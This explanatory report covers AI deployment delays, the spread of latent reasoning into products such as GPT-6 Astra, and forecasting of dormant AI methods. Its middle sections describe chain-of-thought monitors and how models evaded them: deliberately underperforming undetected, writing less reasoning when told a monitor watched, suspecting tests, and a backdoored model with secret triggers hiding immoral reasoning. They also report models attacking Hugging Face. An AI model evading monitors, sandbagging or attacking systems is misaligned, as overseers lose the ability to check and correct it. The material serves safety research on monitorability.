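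Secrecy also makes it harder for companies to agree to slow down. In September 2026, Amodei called for developers to pace the frontier, and the heads of several rival companies voiced support. Later that month, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analysed when such restraint could last without government help. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a constant speed below their maximum. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is high enough, keeping pace with safety research is in each firm's own interest. If the risk is low, they race. In between, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

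The two economists then add a deployment lag, during which a firm's new capabilities are invisible to its rival. The longer the lag, the larger the lead that a firm can build before the rival reacts, and so the more tempting it is to cheat. Suppose that both firms have agreed to move at speed g and one secretly races at full speed for a lag of L months. Its lead when the rival finds out is

(1 − g) × L

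If g is 0.5, a two-month lag gives the cheating company a lead equal to one month of full-speed work, and a six-month lag gives it a lead of three months. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies need to be open about their internal capabilities for pacing to last.

The model assumes that new capabilities bring neither profit nor danger until the firm deploys them. Neither assumption holds in practice. Companies use unreleased AI systems to speed up their own research, which makes cheating more attractive, and some of those systems have already caused security incidents, which should make it less attractive. The harm in the model also comes from secrecy, whereas a company that announces a system and then withholds it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, gives its rivals a chance to respond.

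### Are the waits getting shorter?

The dates below use the first public demonstration and the first product of the same general kind, whoever sold it.

| System | Main cause of the wait | Wait | What ended it | First users | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | Liability and inconvenience | From 1979, never ended | Nothing | Researchers | None known |
| Driverless cars | Rare but fatal failures | 1995 to 2018, 23 years | Better technology, limited areas, permissive law | Researchers and test drivers | Before paid service |
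| Face search | Restraint by large firms | 2011 to 2016 or 2017, 5–6 years | Start-ups with less to lose | Developers and, at Clearview, investors | After launch |
| Google's chatbots | Reputation | 2020 to 2022, under 3 years | Competitors' releases | Google staff | Mostly after release |
| Mythos Preview | Misuse | April to June 2026, 9 weeks | New safeguards | Anthropic and selected organisations | No clear case before general sale |

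The waits get shorter down the table, but much of that could come from how the cases were chosen. A system first shown in 2026 can't have waited more than a few months yet, and recent systems that are still unused don't appear in the table. The causes also differ from row to row, so the table can't show that any one cause now delays products less than it used to.

The case that waits are getting shorter is stronger for systems that a company chooses to hold back. More companies can now build advanced models, and rivals are often only months behind. Google could leave its chatbots unreleased for almost three years partly because nobody else had a popular one, and a company in that position today would probably have less time. Safeguards that block only dangerous requests also let a company sell most of a model's abilities sooner. The trend could reverse, though. Anthropic paused the general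 release of new frontier models in November 2026, and a law that applied to every developer would remove much of the pressure to release first.

Delays caused by liability or rare failures have shortened much less. Software improves quickly, but regulators still need evidence from use on patients and public roads, and someone still has to accept liability when a system fails. Waymo can now open in a new American city far faster than it opened in its first, but London's first robotaxis still carry a driver. Bengio and colleagues report that experts expect driverless vehicles to still be in limited use in 2030.

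Sarma and colleagues report that the median estimate in a large survey of AI researchers was 2047 for when machines could outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. The 69-year gap is hard to take literally, because answers to such questions shift by a decade or more depending on the wording. But the respondents clearly didn't expect employers to use an ability as soon as it existed.

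## What happened when AI reasoning without words went from research papers into products?

Latent reasoning reached a major commercial product on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Two days earlier, the technology publication The Information had reported that Astra does part of its reasoning by running some of its layers more than once, which produces no text for a monitor to read. By the release, safety researchers already had measures of hidden reasoning, tests that OpenAI could run and a public warning more than a year old. But they had not agreed on a limit for how much a model may reason without words, and nobody had shown that a monitor for such reasoning worked on a leading model.

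Few AI capabilities have attracted this much safety work before a company sold them, so this episode is the closest thing to a test of whether such work is useful. But it is only one case, and nobody can know what would have happened in 2026 without the warnings.

### How a model can reason without writing

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, and each layer changes that list in turn. After the last layer, the model uses the list to choose the next token, adds that token to the text and starts again. If a problem needs more steps than the layers can do in one pass, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back. For (3 + 4) × 5 − 6, a chain of thought might contain 7, then 35, then 29, and a monitor can check each number.

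With recurrent depth, the model sends the list through some of its layers several times before it chooses a token. People also call this design a looped transformer. If e is the token's original list, s is the working list and f stands for the looped layers, each pass computes

sᵣ₊₁ = f(sᵣ, e)

and only the final s goes on to produce a token. The model might work out 7 on the first pass, 35 on the second and 29 on the third, then write only 29. (Real loops needn't divide a problem so neatly.) A reader still sees every token in the chain of thought, but the model may need fewer of them.

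Continuous thought gets rid of the tokens themselves. Normally a model boils its final list down to a single token and reads that token at the next step. A continuous-thought model feeds the list straight back in:

xₜ₊₁ = hₜ

where hₜ is the list after the last layer at step t, and xₜ₊₁ is the input to the next step. The model can go on like this for many steps, during which a reader sees nothing at all.

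A list of numbers can also carry much more information than a token. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, chooses each token from 50,257 options, so a token carries at most about 16 bits (log₂ 50,257). The smallest GPT-2 has an internal list of 768 numbers, which could hold 12,288 bits at 16 bits per number, although no model uses all of that capacity.

### The research

Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues published *Universal Transformers* in 2018, about a year after the transformer appeared. They replaced the usual stack of different layers with one layer that the model applied repeatedly, and let the model learn to stop early on easy words. Their model beat an ordinary transformer by 0.9 points on a standard test of English-to-German translation, but developers still scaled up the ordinary design. Reusing a layer takes as much computation as adding a new one, and a new layer can also store more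 knowledge.

In December 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues, mostly at Meta, introduced Coconut, a version of GPT-2 that reasons in continuous thoughts. They trained the model on written solutions, then replaced the written steps with continuous thoughts, one step at a time. On puzzles that required searching a web of made-up facts, Coconut got 97% right, compared with 77.5% for the same model with a written chain of thought, and it used about 14 steps and tokens instead of 49. Hao's team thinks Coconut could keep several possible routes open at once, whereas a written sentence commits the model to one. On school mathematics problems, Coconut did worse than written reasoning, scoring 34.1% against 42.9%.

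In February 2025 Jonas Geiping and colleagues tried recurrent depth on a larger scale. Their model, Huginn, had 3.5 billion weights and learned from 800 billion tokens. It had two layers for reading the input, four looped layers and two for producing the output. With 32 loops, each token therefore went through

2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132

layer passes, in a model with only eight layers. Huginn solved almost no school mathematics problems with one loop and roughly 40% with 32. Geiping and colleagues had varied the number of loops during training, so a user could turn it up later without retraining the model.

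Recurrent depth had a dormancy period of eight years counting from *Universal Transformers*, or 19 months counting from Huginn, the first demonstration in a general language model of any size. Including the few small, publicly downloadable looped models released shortly before Astra would shorten both figures slightly. Continuous thought still has no known product.

### Safety work before the products

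In July 2025, dozens of researchers from the leading AI companies, universities and government institutes jointly published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), on how well a monitor can tell what a model is doing from its written reasoning. They gave two reasons to expect such monitoring to work: some tasks take too many steps for a model to do without writing, and models tend to write their thoughts down even when they don't have to. They called the opportunity to monitor models this way fragile and listed latent reasoning among the threats to it. They asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when choosing a design.

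The claim that long tasks require writing depends on how a transformer is built. While a model works on a token, results pass only from lower layers to higher ones. A result at the top can get back to the bottom only if the model writes it down. In March 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind turned this into a measure called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of calculations a model can do without an intermediate step that a person can read.

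Counting each layer as one calculation gives a rough idea of how it works, though Google DeepMind counts much smaller operations:

| Model | Calculation | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 48 layers | 48 | 48 |
| Looped, 24 layers, 12 of which run three times | 12 + (12 × 3) | 48 |
| Continuous thought, 48 layers, ten hidden steps | 48 × 10 | 480 |

On this measure, the looped model is no more worrying than an ordinary one with twice as many layers. The measure is an upper bound on how much reasoning a model could hide, and a model may hide far less. The researchers calculated bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models and released a program that does the same for other networks.

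The bound on hidden reasoning can fail, depending on how a model stores intermediate results. Transformers store these results for earlier tokens to avoid recalculating them. In an ordinary model, each layer can read only what lower layers stored. Some looped models save memory by sharing one store among all the loops, so an early loop on one token can read what a late loop produced on the token before. Hidden reasoning could then continue from token to token while the written text was just filler. With 36 looped passes per token and 1,000 tokens, the longest hidden chain could in principle reach 36,000 passes, so capping the loops per token would do little to limit hidden reasoning. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how Astra stores these results.

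Other researchers measured how much models could do without writing out their reasoning. In December 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, made models answer competition mathematics problems immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 could solve about half of the problems that would take a typical contestant 3.5 minutes. This "time horizon" had been doubling roughly every nine months. Claude estimated how long contestants would take, so the minutes are approximate. A June 2026 study also found a time horizon of about three minutes of human-equivalent work. Experiments on open models suggested that 1.3 times as many layers would double the time horizon, although those models differed in other ways too.

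OpenAI built its own tests. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues proposed three kinds, which OpenAI announced in December 2025 in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. In one, the tester slips the model a hint, and a monitor has to tell whether the hint changed the answer. In another, the monitor has to identify the steps a model took on a problem with few possible solutions. In the third, the monitor has to predict something about the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* followed in January 2026 and aimed to work out how much monitoring, and what kind, a powerful agent needs.

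OpenAI also helped test whether models could change their written reasoning on request, for instance by avoiding certain words. The models mostly couldn't at the time, and OpenAI published the result as good news in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*.

Hardly anyone tried to build a monitor for latent reasoning itself. *Ulterior Motives*, from April 2026, is the main exception. It used a continuous-thought model and 12,000 social situations, each with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning. The model learned two secret triggers, one that made its hidden reasoning immoral and another that let that reasoning affect its answer. With only the first trigger present, the model reasoned immorally but gave an acceptable answer, so its output did not reveal the immoral reasoning.

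The study then trained a linear probe, a formula that takes a weighted sum of a model's internal numbers and checks whether it passes a threshold. The probe was trained on cases in which the answers revealed the bad reasoning, but it also detected with high accuracy the cases in which they didn't. The signal was clearest in the first few hidden steps.

That result is encouraging for a small field, but the experiment was easier than the real problem. The experimenters had installed a trigger that caused the bad reasoning, so they had perfectly labelled examples to train the probe on. A model that became deceptive by itself might look different inside, and there would be no labelled examples of its deception. The probe was also built for continuous thought, while the first major product used recurrent depth.

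### The report about Astra

*What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports that The Information's source was an anonymous person with knowledge of Astra's development. Greenblatt responded that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He was mainly worried about later models. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), an extract from a TechCrunch story, quotes him as expecting a "natural progression" towards models that reason almost entirely in latent space. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, similarly argued that even if Astra was no harder to monitor than earlier models, OpenAI could now increase the recurrence massively.

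Companies have good commercial reasons to build products that reason without words. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...*, cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Hidden reasoning is also harder for competitors to copy, since they can't train their own models on steps they never see.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim notes that Pachocki didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence, and according to Kahn, OpenAI researchers said they had limited it to keep the model's reasoning legible. The comparison with GPT-4 is somewhat reassuring, because GPT-4 couldn't do much without writing out its reasoning. But OpenAI has never published how many layers GPT-4 has, so outsiders can't use the comparison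 to calculate Astra's depth. They also can't tell from it whether OpenAI trained Astra to use more loops than the released version runs.

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, thought people were reading too much into the design. He argued that looping adds computation before each token, as making a model bigger does, and doesn't suppress a chain of thought. That is consistent with opaque serial depth, which treats extra loops and extra layers alike. In practice, though, adding loops may only require changing a setting, while adding layers requires training a larger model.

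Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was accurate, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few "redlines". The redline was informal, but Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had co-written the July 2025 statement asking developers to report such changes. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with proper technical specifications, because other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't.

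### What OpenAI's tests found

On the day of the release, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) disclosed a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability. The comparisons below are with OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics time horizon without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| How often the model obeyed instructions about its chain of thought | 16.1% | 60.9% |
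| Share of deliberate wrong answers that a monitor caught from the chain of thought, when the model was trying to hide them | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |
| Flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

In measurements by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra's time horizon is 8.6 times as long as Sol's, or about three doublings. At Greenblatt's rate of one doubling every nine months, that would be more than two years of progress in a single release. The institute cautioned that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its score.

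The figures for obeying instructions come from chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens. GPT-5.5, the model before Sol, obeyed 1.7% of the time, so OpenAI's reassurance on this point held for only a few releases. In one example, OpenAI asked Astra a trivia question and told it to think about anything except the question. Astra filled its chain of thought with a description of sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly.

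To test deliberate wrong answers, the testers gave both models multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects and told them to underperform without getting caught. The monitor that OpenAI uses in practice, which checks actions as well as reasoning, caught almost none of the deliberate underperformance from either model. A wrong answer looks the same whether or not it is deliberate. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that chose to underperform.

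Monitors did much better when the misbehaviour involved visible actions. The testers told Astra to attack a decoy server, and a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack. When they mentioned to Astra that such a monitor was watching, without asking it to hide anything, Astra wrote much less reasoning and the monitor missed some of the attacks. In a few of them, Astra wrote no reasoning. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every one.

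Astra couldn't hide long reasoning either. OpenAI gave it mathematics problems that normally took it 1,000 to 32,000 tokens and told it to solve them secretly during a programming job. A monitor with access to the full record detected this every time. This fits the argument from July 2025 that models have to reason in words to do long tasks, though the tasks they can do without words have become much longer.

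OpenAI released Astra anyway mainly because the model seems to misbehave less, as measured by the flags in the last row of the table. But a monitor produced those flags, and Astra is harder to monitor, so the number may have fallen partly because the monitor missed some misbehaviour. Astra also showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The number of flags fell by a similar proportion when OpenAI left out tasks in which either model had voiced such a suspicion. This is some evidence that the suspicions don't explain the fall, but it only covers suspicions that the models wrote down.

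### Inkling 2 Mini

Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, became the second company to release a looped model when it released Inkling 2 Mini on 20 November 2026, eleven weeks after Astra. Anyone can download the model and run it on a laptop. Models take months to develop, so Thinking Machines may have chosen the design before it heard about Astra, even though the timing looks like the race that Kokotajlo feared.

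Inkling 2 Mini has 24 layers in four blocks of six. The first and last blocks run once for each token and the middle two run three times, which makes 48 layer passes. *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's own comparison with a version that had no loops. That version cost 7.5% less to train but needed 140% more computing power in use to perform as well, so the looped version is more economical for a model with many users.

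Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) was unusually open about the drawback that looping lets a model reason longer without writing its reasoning down. The company tested this on a research version with an adjustable number of loops. The model's time horizon without written reasoning rose from 16 seconds with one pass to 37 seconds with three. As the loops increased, its chain of thought got shorter but stayed legible, and the model showed no upward trend on sabotage tests.

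The sabotage result is the least informative, because a small model may be too weak to sabotage much no matter how many loops it uses. Thinking Machines also had an interest in the outcome, but it released the adjustable version too, so outsiders can repeat the tests, which they can't do with Astra.

Inkling 2 Mini, which uses three loops, evidently still needs to write a lot. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) reports that it wrote about 152,000 tokens per task in tests, compared with about 110,000 for Qwen3.8 27B, which has the same overall score. Even so, Inkling 2 Mini cost about one-sixth as much per task.

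More loops could change that. On one test of step-by-step reasoning, the adjustable version kept improving up to ten loops, twice as many as it used in training, which supports Shlegeris's worry that a company could simply increase recurrence. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a tiny model that was still getting better at hard Sudoku puzzles after 20,000 steps. But Sudoku suits looping unusually well, since one can solve it by applying the same few rules repeatedly. In large language models, the number of loops has fallen since Huginn. Ouro used four in 2025, and Loopie, a much bigger model from July 2026, used two. That suggests a few loops currently give the most improvement for the computing power used.

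### How much of the change came from looping?

Looping probably explains only part of the fall in Astra's monitorability. The clearest evidence comes from the research version of Inkling 2 Mini, in which only the number of loops varied. Going from one pass to three multiplied its time horizon by 37/16 ≈ 2.3. If the research version has the same layout as the product, that change doubled its depth. The estimate from open models is that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the time horizon, which implies that twice the depth would multiply it by about 6. Repeating layers therefore seems to add much less hidden reasoning than adding new ones, although the two tests may not be comparable.

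Astra's time horizon is 8.6 times Sol's. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Astra is twice as deep as Sol, but even if it were, looping would account for a factor of 2.3 and leave a factor of 3.7 unexplained. Astra's time horizon is also about 50 times that of the three-loop Inkling model, so something other than looping must matter a great deal.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) reports that models reason better without writing when they are better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make models better at controlling what they write. In September, OpenAI had been "quite confident" that architecture had not caused Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, but that statement did not cover the ability to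 reason without one.

This makes the problem harder to avoid. Companies could preserve monitorability by not looping if looping were the main cause, but if better prediction is enough to make models harder to monitor, every more capable model will be harder to monitor, as OpenAI expects. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Pachocki as writing that "our ability to rely on CoT [chain-of-thought] monitoring is progressively diminishing". The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening across the models the institute has tested.

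### What the early work achieved

The early studies had very different fates:

| Early work | Time before Astra | Known use on the products |
|---|---|---|
| Joint statement on monitorability | 14 months | OpenAI published the fall in monitorability, but few details of the design |
| OpenAI's monitorability tests | 9 months | OpenAI ran them on Astra |
| Time horizons without written reasoning | 8 months | The AI Security Institute measured Astra's, and Thinking Machines measured its research model's |
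| Opaque serial depth | 6 months | No published figure for Astra |
| Probe for continuous thought | 5 months | None |

The tests were the most useful part. Without them, OpenAI might have noticed that Astra wrote less, but it couldn't have measured how much worse its monitors had become, and the public probably wouldn't have found out at all. The tests transferred easily because they measure what a model can do, whatever its design. Specific findings went out of date more quickly. The finding that models struggle to control their chains of thought was outdated within months, but the test behind it revealed the change.

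The early work produced no proven monitor for latent reasoning. OpenAI says it is investigating monitors that read a model's internal numbers, as *Ulterior Motives* did, but it is not certain that such methods will be enough. Looped models might be fairly easy to read this way, because if a model can stop after any number of loops, its internal state after each loop has to be convertible into a token. A monitor could read those tokens too. In informal tests on Ouro, though, the token was the same after every loop more than 95% of the time, and when it changed, it often changed only the phrasing.

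There are no binding limits either. OpenAI has promised not to accept further losses of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it hasn't said what the limit is. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks laws may be necessary to stop a race to the bottom. Winter (2026) also argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI companies shouldn't gain capabilities by sacrificing scrutiny.

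More warnings would hardly have helped, since OpenAI's chief scientist had put his name to one. More work on looping alone might not have helped much either, if most of the change came from better models. Monitors that work on hidden reasoning in any design would have been useful, and the early researchers could have started on them without guessing which architecture would succeed. They could have practised on ordinary models, which were already doing minutes of work without writing out their reasoning.

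The best missed opportunity was probably a numerical limit on opaque serial depth. Google DeepMind published its definition of that measure six months before Astra, when OpenAI had probably already settled on the design. If the definition had come out with the joint statement in July 2025, companies could have agreed on a maximum depth without giving anything up, because none of them was known to be selling a looped model. They might have refused, or abandoned the limit once they saw how much computing power looping saves. But outsiders would at least have had a number to hold them to, instead of a comparison with a model whose size is secret.

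The early work may have restrained OpenAI. The company says it limited recurrence to keep Astra's reasoning legible, and it would have had little reason to do so if nobody had persuaded it that legibility mattered. However, a small number of loops also currently seems cheapest, so OpenAI might have built the same model anyway. Better evidence will come if many loops become profitable and OpenAI has to give something up to keep its word.

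Meanwhile, researchers and engineers hadn't finished applying the monitoring methods that already worked. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Kahn reports that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could reconstruct what had happened. According to Hashim, many people have argued that better monitoring could have stopped the attack much sooner. OpenAI had been monitoring its employees' coding sessions and many of its training runs, but it extended monitoring to all of its newest model's evaluations only after the attack. Extending it took engineering and computing power rather than a new discovery, and doing so in the spring might have prevented more harm in 2026 than any of the studies of latent reasoning did.

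## Can anyone tell which dormant capability will be used next?

Nobody can reliably predict which dormant capability will enter products next, let alone in which year. Forecasters are better at predicting what will eventually work, and a few observable signs improve the odds of guessing right. But most neglected ideas stay neglected, so even a good sign is usually a false alarm.

The best data on neglect come from scientific papers, because databases record when other papers cited each one. Citations don't measure commercial use, and many important papers never lead to a product. But the databases include papers that hardly anyone cited, while lists of famous inventions leave out neglected work.

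### Papers recognised late

A "sleeping beauty" is a paper that gets little notice for years and then suddenly attracts many citations. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) searched for them among 22 million natural and social science papers published over more than a century.

To score a paper, they draw a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to its citations in its best year. They then add up how far the real citations fall below that line:

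B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

where cₜ is the number of citations t years after publication, ℓₜ is the height of the line in that year, and the sum runs up to the best year. Suppose that a paper gets no citations until year 5, when it gets ten. The line rises by two a year, so B = 0 + 2 + 4 + 6 + 8 + 0 = 20. If the ten citations had come in year 10 instead, B would be 45. A paper whose citations grow steadily scores zero.

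A 1906 chemistry paper on how dissolved substances stick to surfaces has the highest score, 11,600. Its citations began rising sharply in 2002. A 1958 recipe for graphite oxide ranks second. Its citations began rising sharply in 2007, three years after physicists reported isolating graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick that chemists can make from graphite oxide. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what statisticians now call principal component analysis, a standard way to simplify data with many variables, did not see a sharp rise until 2002.

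Ke and colleagues found that papers' scores form a continuous range, with no gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, and concluded that late recognition is not exceptional. Success after a long delay is still rare. Van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, counted 1,155,532 papers in engineering and computer science that averaged at most one citation a year for ten years. Only 367, or about one in 3,150, averaged at least five a year over the next ten. In physics, the proportion was about one in 2,660.

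The chance also falls the longer the neglect lasts. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (van Raan and Winnink, 2019) counts 1,568 medical papers from 1998 to 2002 that took off after five years of neglect, but only 194 that did so after ten. Almost all neglected papers stay neglected, so the pool of candidates was nearly as large at ten years as at five, and each paper's chance of taking off was about one-eighth as high.

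The usual models of citation can't predict sleeping beauties. In these models, papers with many citations attract still more, so a paper with few early citations stays behind. Ke and colleagues tried such a model on physics papers, and the scores it produced were much lower than those in the real data. They also shuffled the citations at random, but so that no paper cited a later one. No shuffled paper scored above 30, while one real paper from 1951 scored 1,722.

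Neither model allows for an event in another field, such as the discovery of graphene. For about 80% of the top 1,000 sleeping beauties, at least three-quarters of the citations came from outside the paper's own discipline. Predicting these revivals would have required watching the fields that might later use the work, as well as the field that produced it.

Some revivals may be due to luck alone. In *A mathematical theory of citing*, Simkin and Roychowdhury simulated scientists who cite a few random recent papers and copy some of those papers' references. One simulated paper got little attention for ten years and then became widely cited, purely by luck. Quentin Burrell reached a similar conclusion in 2005 with a different model. Luck is a less convincing explanation for waits of fifty or a hundred years, and nobody knows what share of ten-year waits it explains. In the simulation, a paper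 that goes a year without a citation is never cited again, so a revival depends on a few people who keep using the idea, as Schmidhuber's group did with LSTM.

Expertise in delayed recognition doesn't seem to help much in predicting it. Eugene Garfield, who pioneered citation indexes, wrote a paper on the topic in 1980. According to *Forsaking your own* (2025), that paper was itself recognized only after 26 years.

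### Right about what, wrong about when

The technology and statistics writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Timing Technology* that people often correctly predict what will work but hardly ever when. His main evidence is Stewart Brand's 1988 book about the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The lab's researchers saw how much a pocket-sized computer would change daily life, and a start-up called General Magic had almost the same vision in 1989. Smartphones took off only in the second half of the 2000s, and most of the profit went to Apple and Google. Even as the boom approached, one observer whom Branwen quotes expected it in 2004 and "was disappointed over and over again".

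A smartphone needs a good screen, a good battery, a fast network and a low price, so a forecast that is right about three of them can still be wrong by years. A forecaster who tracks only missing parts can also get the timing wrong, because sometimes a product goes unbuilt even when everything it needs is available. Palmer Luckey, who founded the virtual reality company Oculus, said that someone could have built his headset in 2007 for a few thousand dollars, but nobody was paying attention.

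Branwen chose a book whose predictions turned out well, and a less famous laboratory's predictions might look worse. His argument about timing is stronger because it rests on people who were right about the technology and still lost money. He advises funders to keep funding varied projects and to retry old failures when conditions change. Safety researchers can tolerate larger timing errors than entrepreneurs can. A start-up that launches three years early may go bankrupt, but a safety method developed that early can still be useful when the product arrives, provided it works on that product.

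### A sudden arrival

Steven Byrnes, whose comparison between AI and immigrants Patel borrowed, expects the most important dormant method to give almost no warning. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he predicts that a brain-like kind of AI will look irrelevant until between zero and two years before superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. His argument has four main premises:

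1. The human brain proves that a general learning method exists. Most of the work happens in the cortex, which repeats roughly the same small unit about 100 million times, so the method may be fairly simple.
2. Language models lack this method. They get most of their ability from imitating human text, which makes them useful early but limits how far they can go beyond what people already know.
3. A brain-like AI would have to learn almost from scratch. Developers would therefore do most of the research before it could do anything that language models can't, and would then need perhaps 0 to 30 person-years more to reach superintelligence.
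4. Training it would take very little computing power, perhaps what a single gaming graphics card can supply, so outsiders would have no giant data centre to watch.

Byrnes thinks this dormancy period may end in superintelligence, which developers could reach while they are still testing the system, before they offer it to customers or even use it much themselves. He therefore wants researchers to prepare while the method is still obscure and good only for small demonstrations. He studies the brain for this reason, since it is available now. He thinks such AI is probably 5 to 25 years away, with at most two years of warning.

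Byrnes concedes that such breakthroughs are rare. In potentially lucrative technologies, people seldom overlook a sudden advance for years after it becomes possible. His exceptions include wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat that became popular in 2025. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved despite a million-dollar prize, to show that people can miss an idea because it is hard to find. Mills reports that a mathematician at Anthropic has since presented a proof made with a research version of Claude. The example still shows that a valuable idea can stay hidden for a long time, but it now counts against Byrnes's second premise, because a language model helped find what people had missed.

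The most serious objection is that a weaker, less efficient version of brain-like AI would probably come first. A company with a large data centre could run a version that needed a thousand times as much computing power as the finished one. The company could sell that version for whatever tasks it did well, or combine it with a language model, and the world would get years of warning. The brain also evolved in small steps, most of which must have been useful by themselves.

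Byrnes replies that a partial version of brain-like AI wouldn't do anything impressive, because language models already do so much. He compares brain-like AI to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled person took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that level took little more. Go programs in general, however, took years to progress from strong amateur play to their first victories over top professionals.

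Byrnes also overlooks cost in his reply. A method that only matched language models, but used a thousandth of the computing power, would immediately be very valuable. AI companies have adopted looped models for much smaller savings. A brain-like AI would therefore probably attract notice before it overtook language models, unless it went from useless to superhuman in a single training run. Byrnes thinks that could happen, but he has no example of it on anything like this scale.

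### A quick replacement

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, starts from a similar assumption and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He supposes the sceptics are right that language models can never match people at everything, and asks how different the replacement would have to be. Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, still expects it to use deep learning. If so, the replacement would be built largely on the same earlier work as current systems.

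Alexander's second premise is that companies won't risk a new approach while language models keep improving with more computing power. His third is that the companies already have untested proposals "lying around" and the data centres to try them in. On this view, if progress stalled, they would find a replacement within months, and improvement would resume at about the old rate. The best forecast would therefore be to extend the current trend, even if today's method has a limit.

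Astra fits part of this account. OpenAI took a method that researchers had described in 2018 and used it in a leading model. But language models were still improving quickly at the time, so companies evidently don't always wait for progress to stall, at least when a change is modest and saves money.

A proposal can go decades without working, which is a problem for Alexander's argument. Backpropagation and convolutional networks were already in print in the late 1980s, when buyers lost interest in expert systems (programs of hand-written rules, such as MYCIN), but AlexNet came more than twenty years later. Alexander could answer that researchers then lacked fast chips and labelled photographs, whereas the data centres now exist. But even with the hardware, a proposal may lack a training technique that nobody has thought of yet, as LSTM did until 2006.

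Outsiders don't know how many of the companies' proposals have already failed in small tests. Alexander gives little reason to expect a different method to improve at the same speed, so the claim that progress would resume at the old rate has the least support. The claim that companies would quickly try many things is much safer.

### Lindy's law

Alexander also estimates how soon a breakthrough as big as the transformer might come. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. The transformer appeared in 2017, so by 2026 the field had gone nine years without another advance of that size, and he expects nine more.

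Let a be the number of years already spent waiting. The chance that the wait ends within t more years is

P = t / (a + t)

To see why, suppose someone checks at a random moment during the wait, so the share of it already over is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The wait ends within t years only if that share is more than a/(a + t), which has probability 1 − a/(a + t) = t/(a + t).

With a = 9, the chance is 9/18 = 50% within nine years and 3/12 = 25% within three. For a breakthrough as big as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, a = 16 and the chance reaches 25% after a little over five years. He therefore argues that even someone who thinks AI needs another advance of that size shouldn't treat its risks as distant.

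The answer depends on what "about as long again" means. Alexander treats nine years as the median wait, with even odds that it is shorter or longer, which gives a 25% chance of arrival within three years. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien civilisations might last, defines the law by the average remaining time instead. If that average is nine years, the chance of arrival within three is 1 − (9/12)² ≈ 44%. The rule of thumb is too imprecise to determine which figure is right.

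A bigger problem is that the formula makes arrival less likely with each year that passes. That may suit ideas that people have tried and abandoned, but it fails if falling computing costs bring more people into the search. Suppose that the chance of a breakthrough in the coming year is 10%, as the formula gives for a nine-year wait. Suppose also that cheaper chips let twice as many teams try each year, and that this doubles the yearly chance:

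| | Lindy's law | Teams double every year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in the first year | 10% | 10% |
| In the second, if it hasn't come yet | 9.1% | 20% |
| In the third, if it hasn't come yet | 8.3% | 40% |
| Chance within three years | 25% | 57% |

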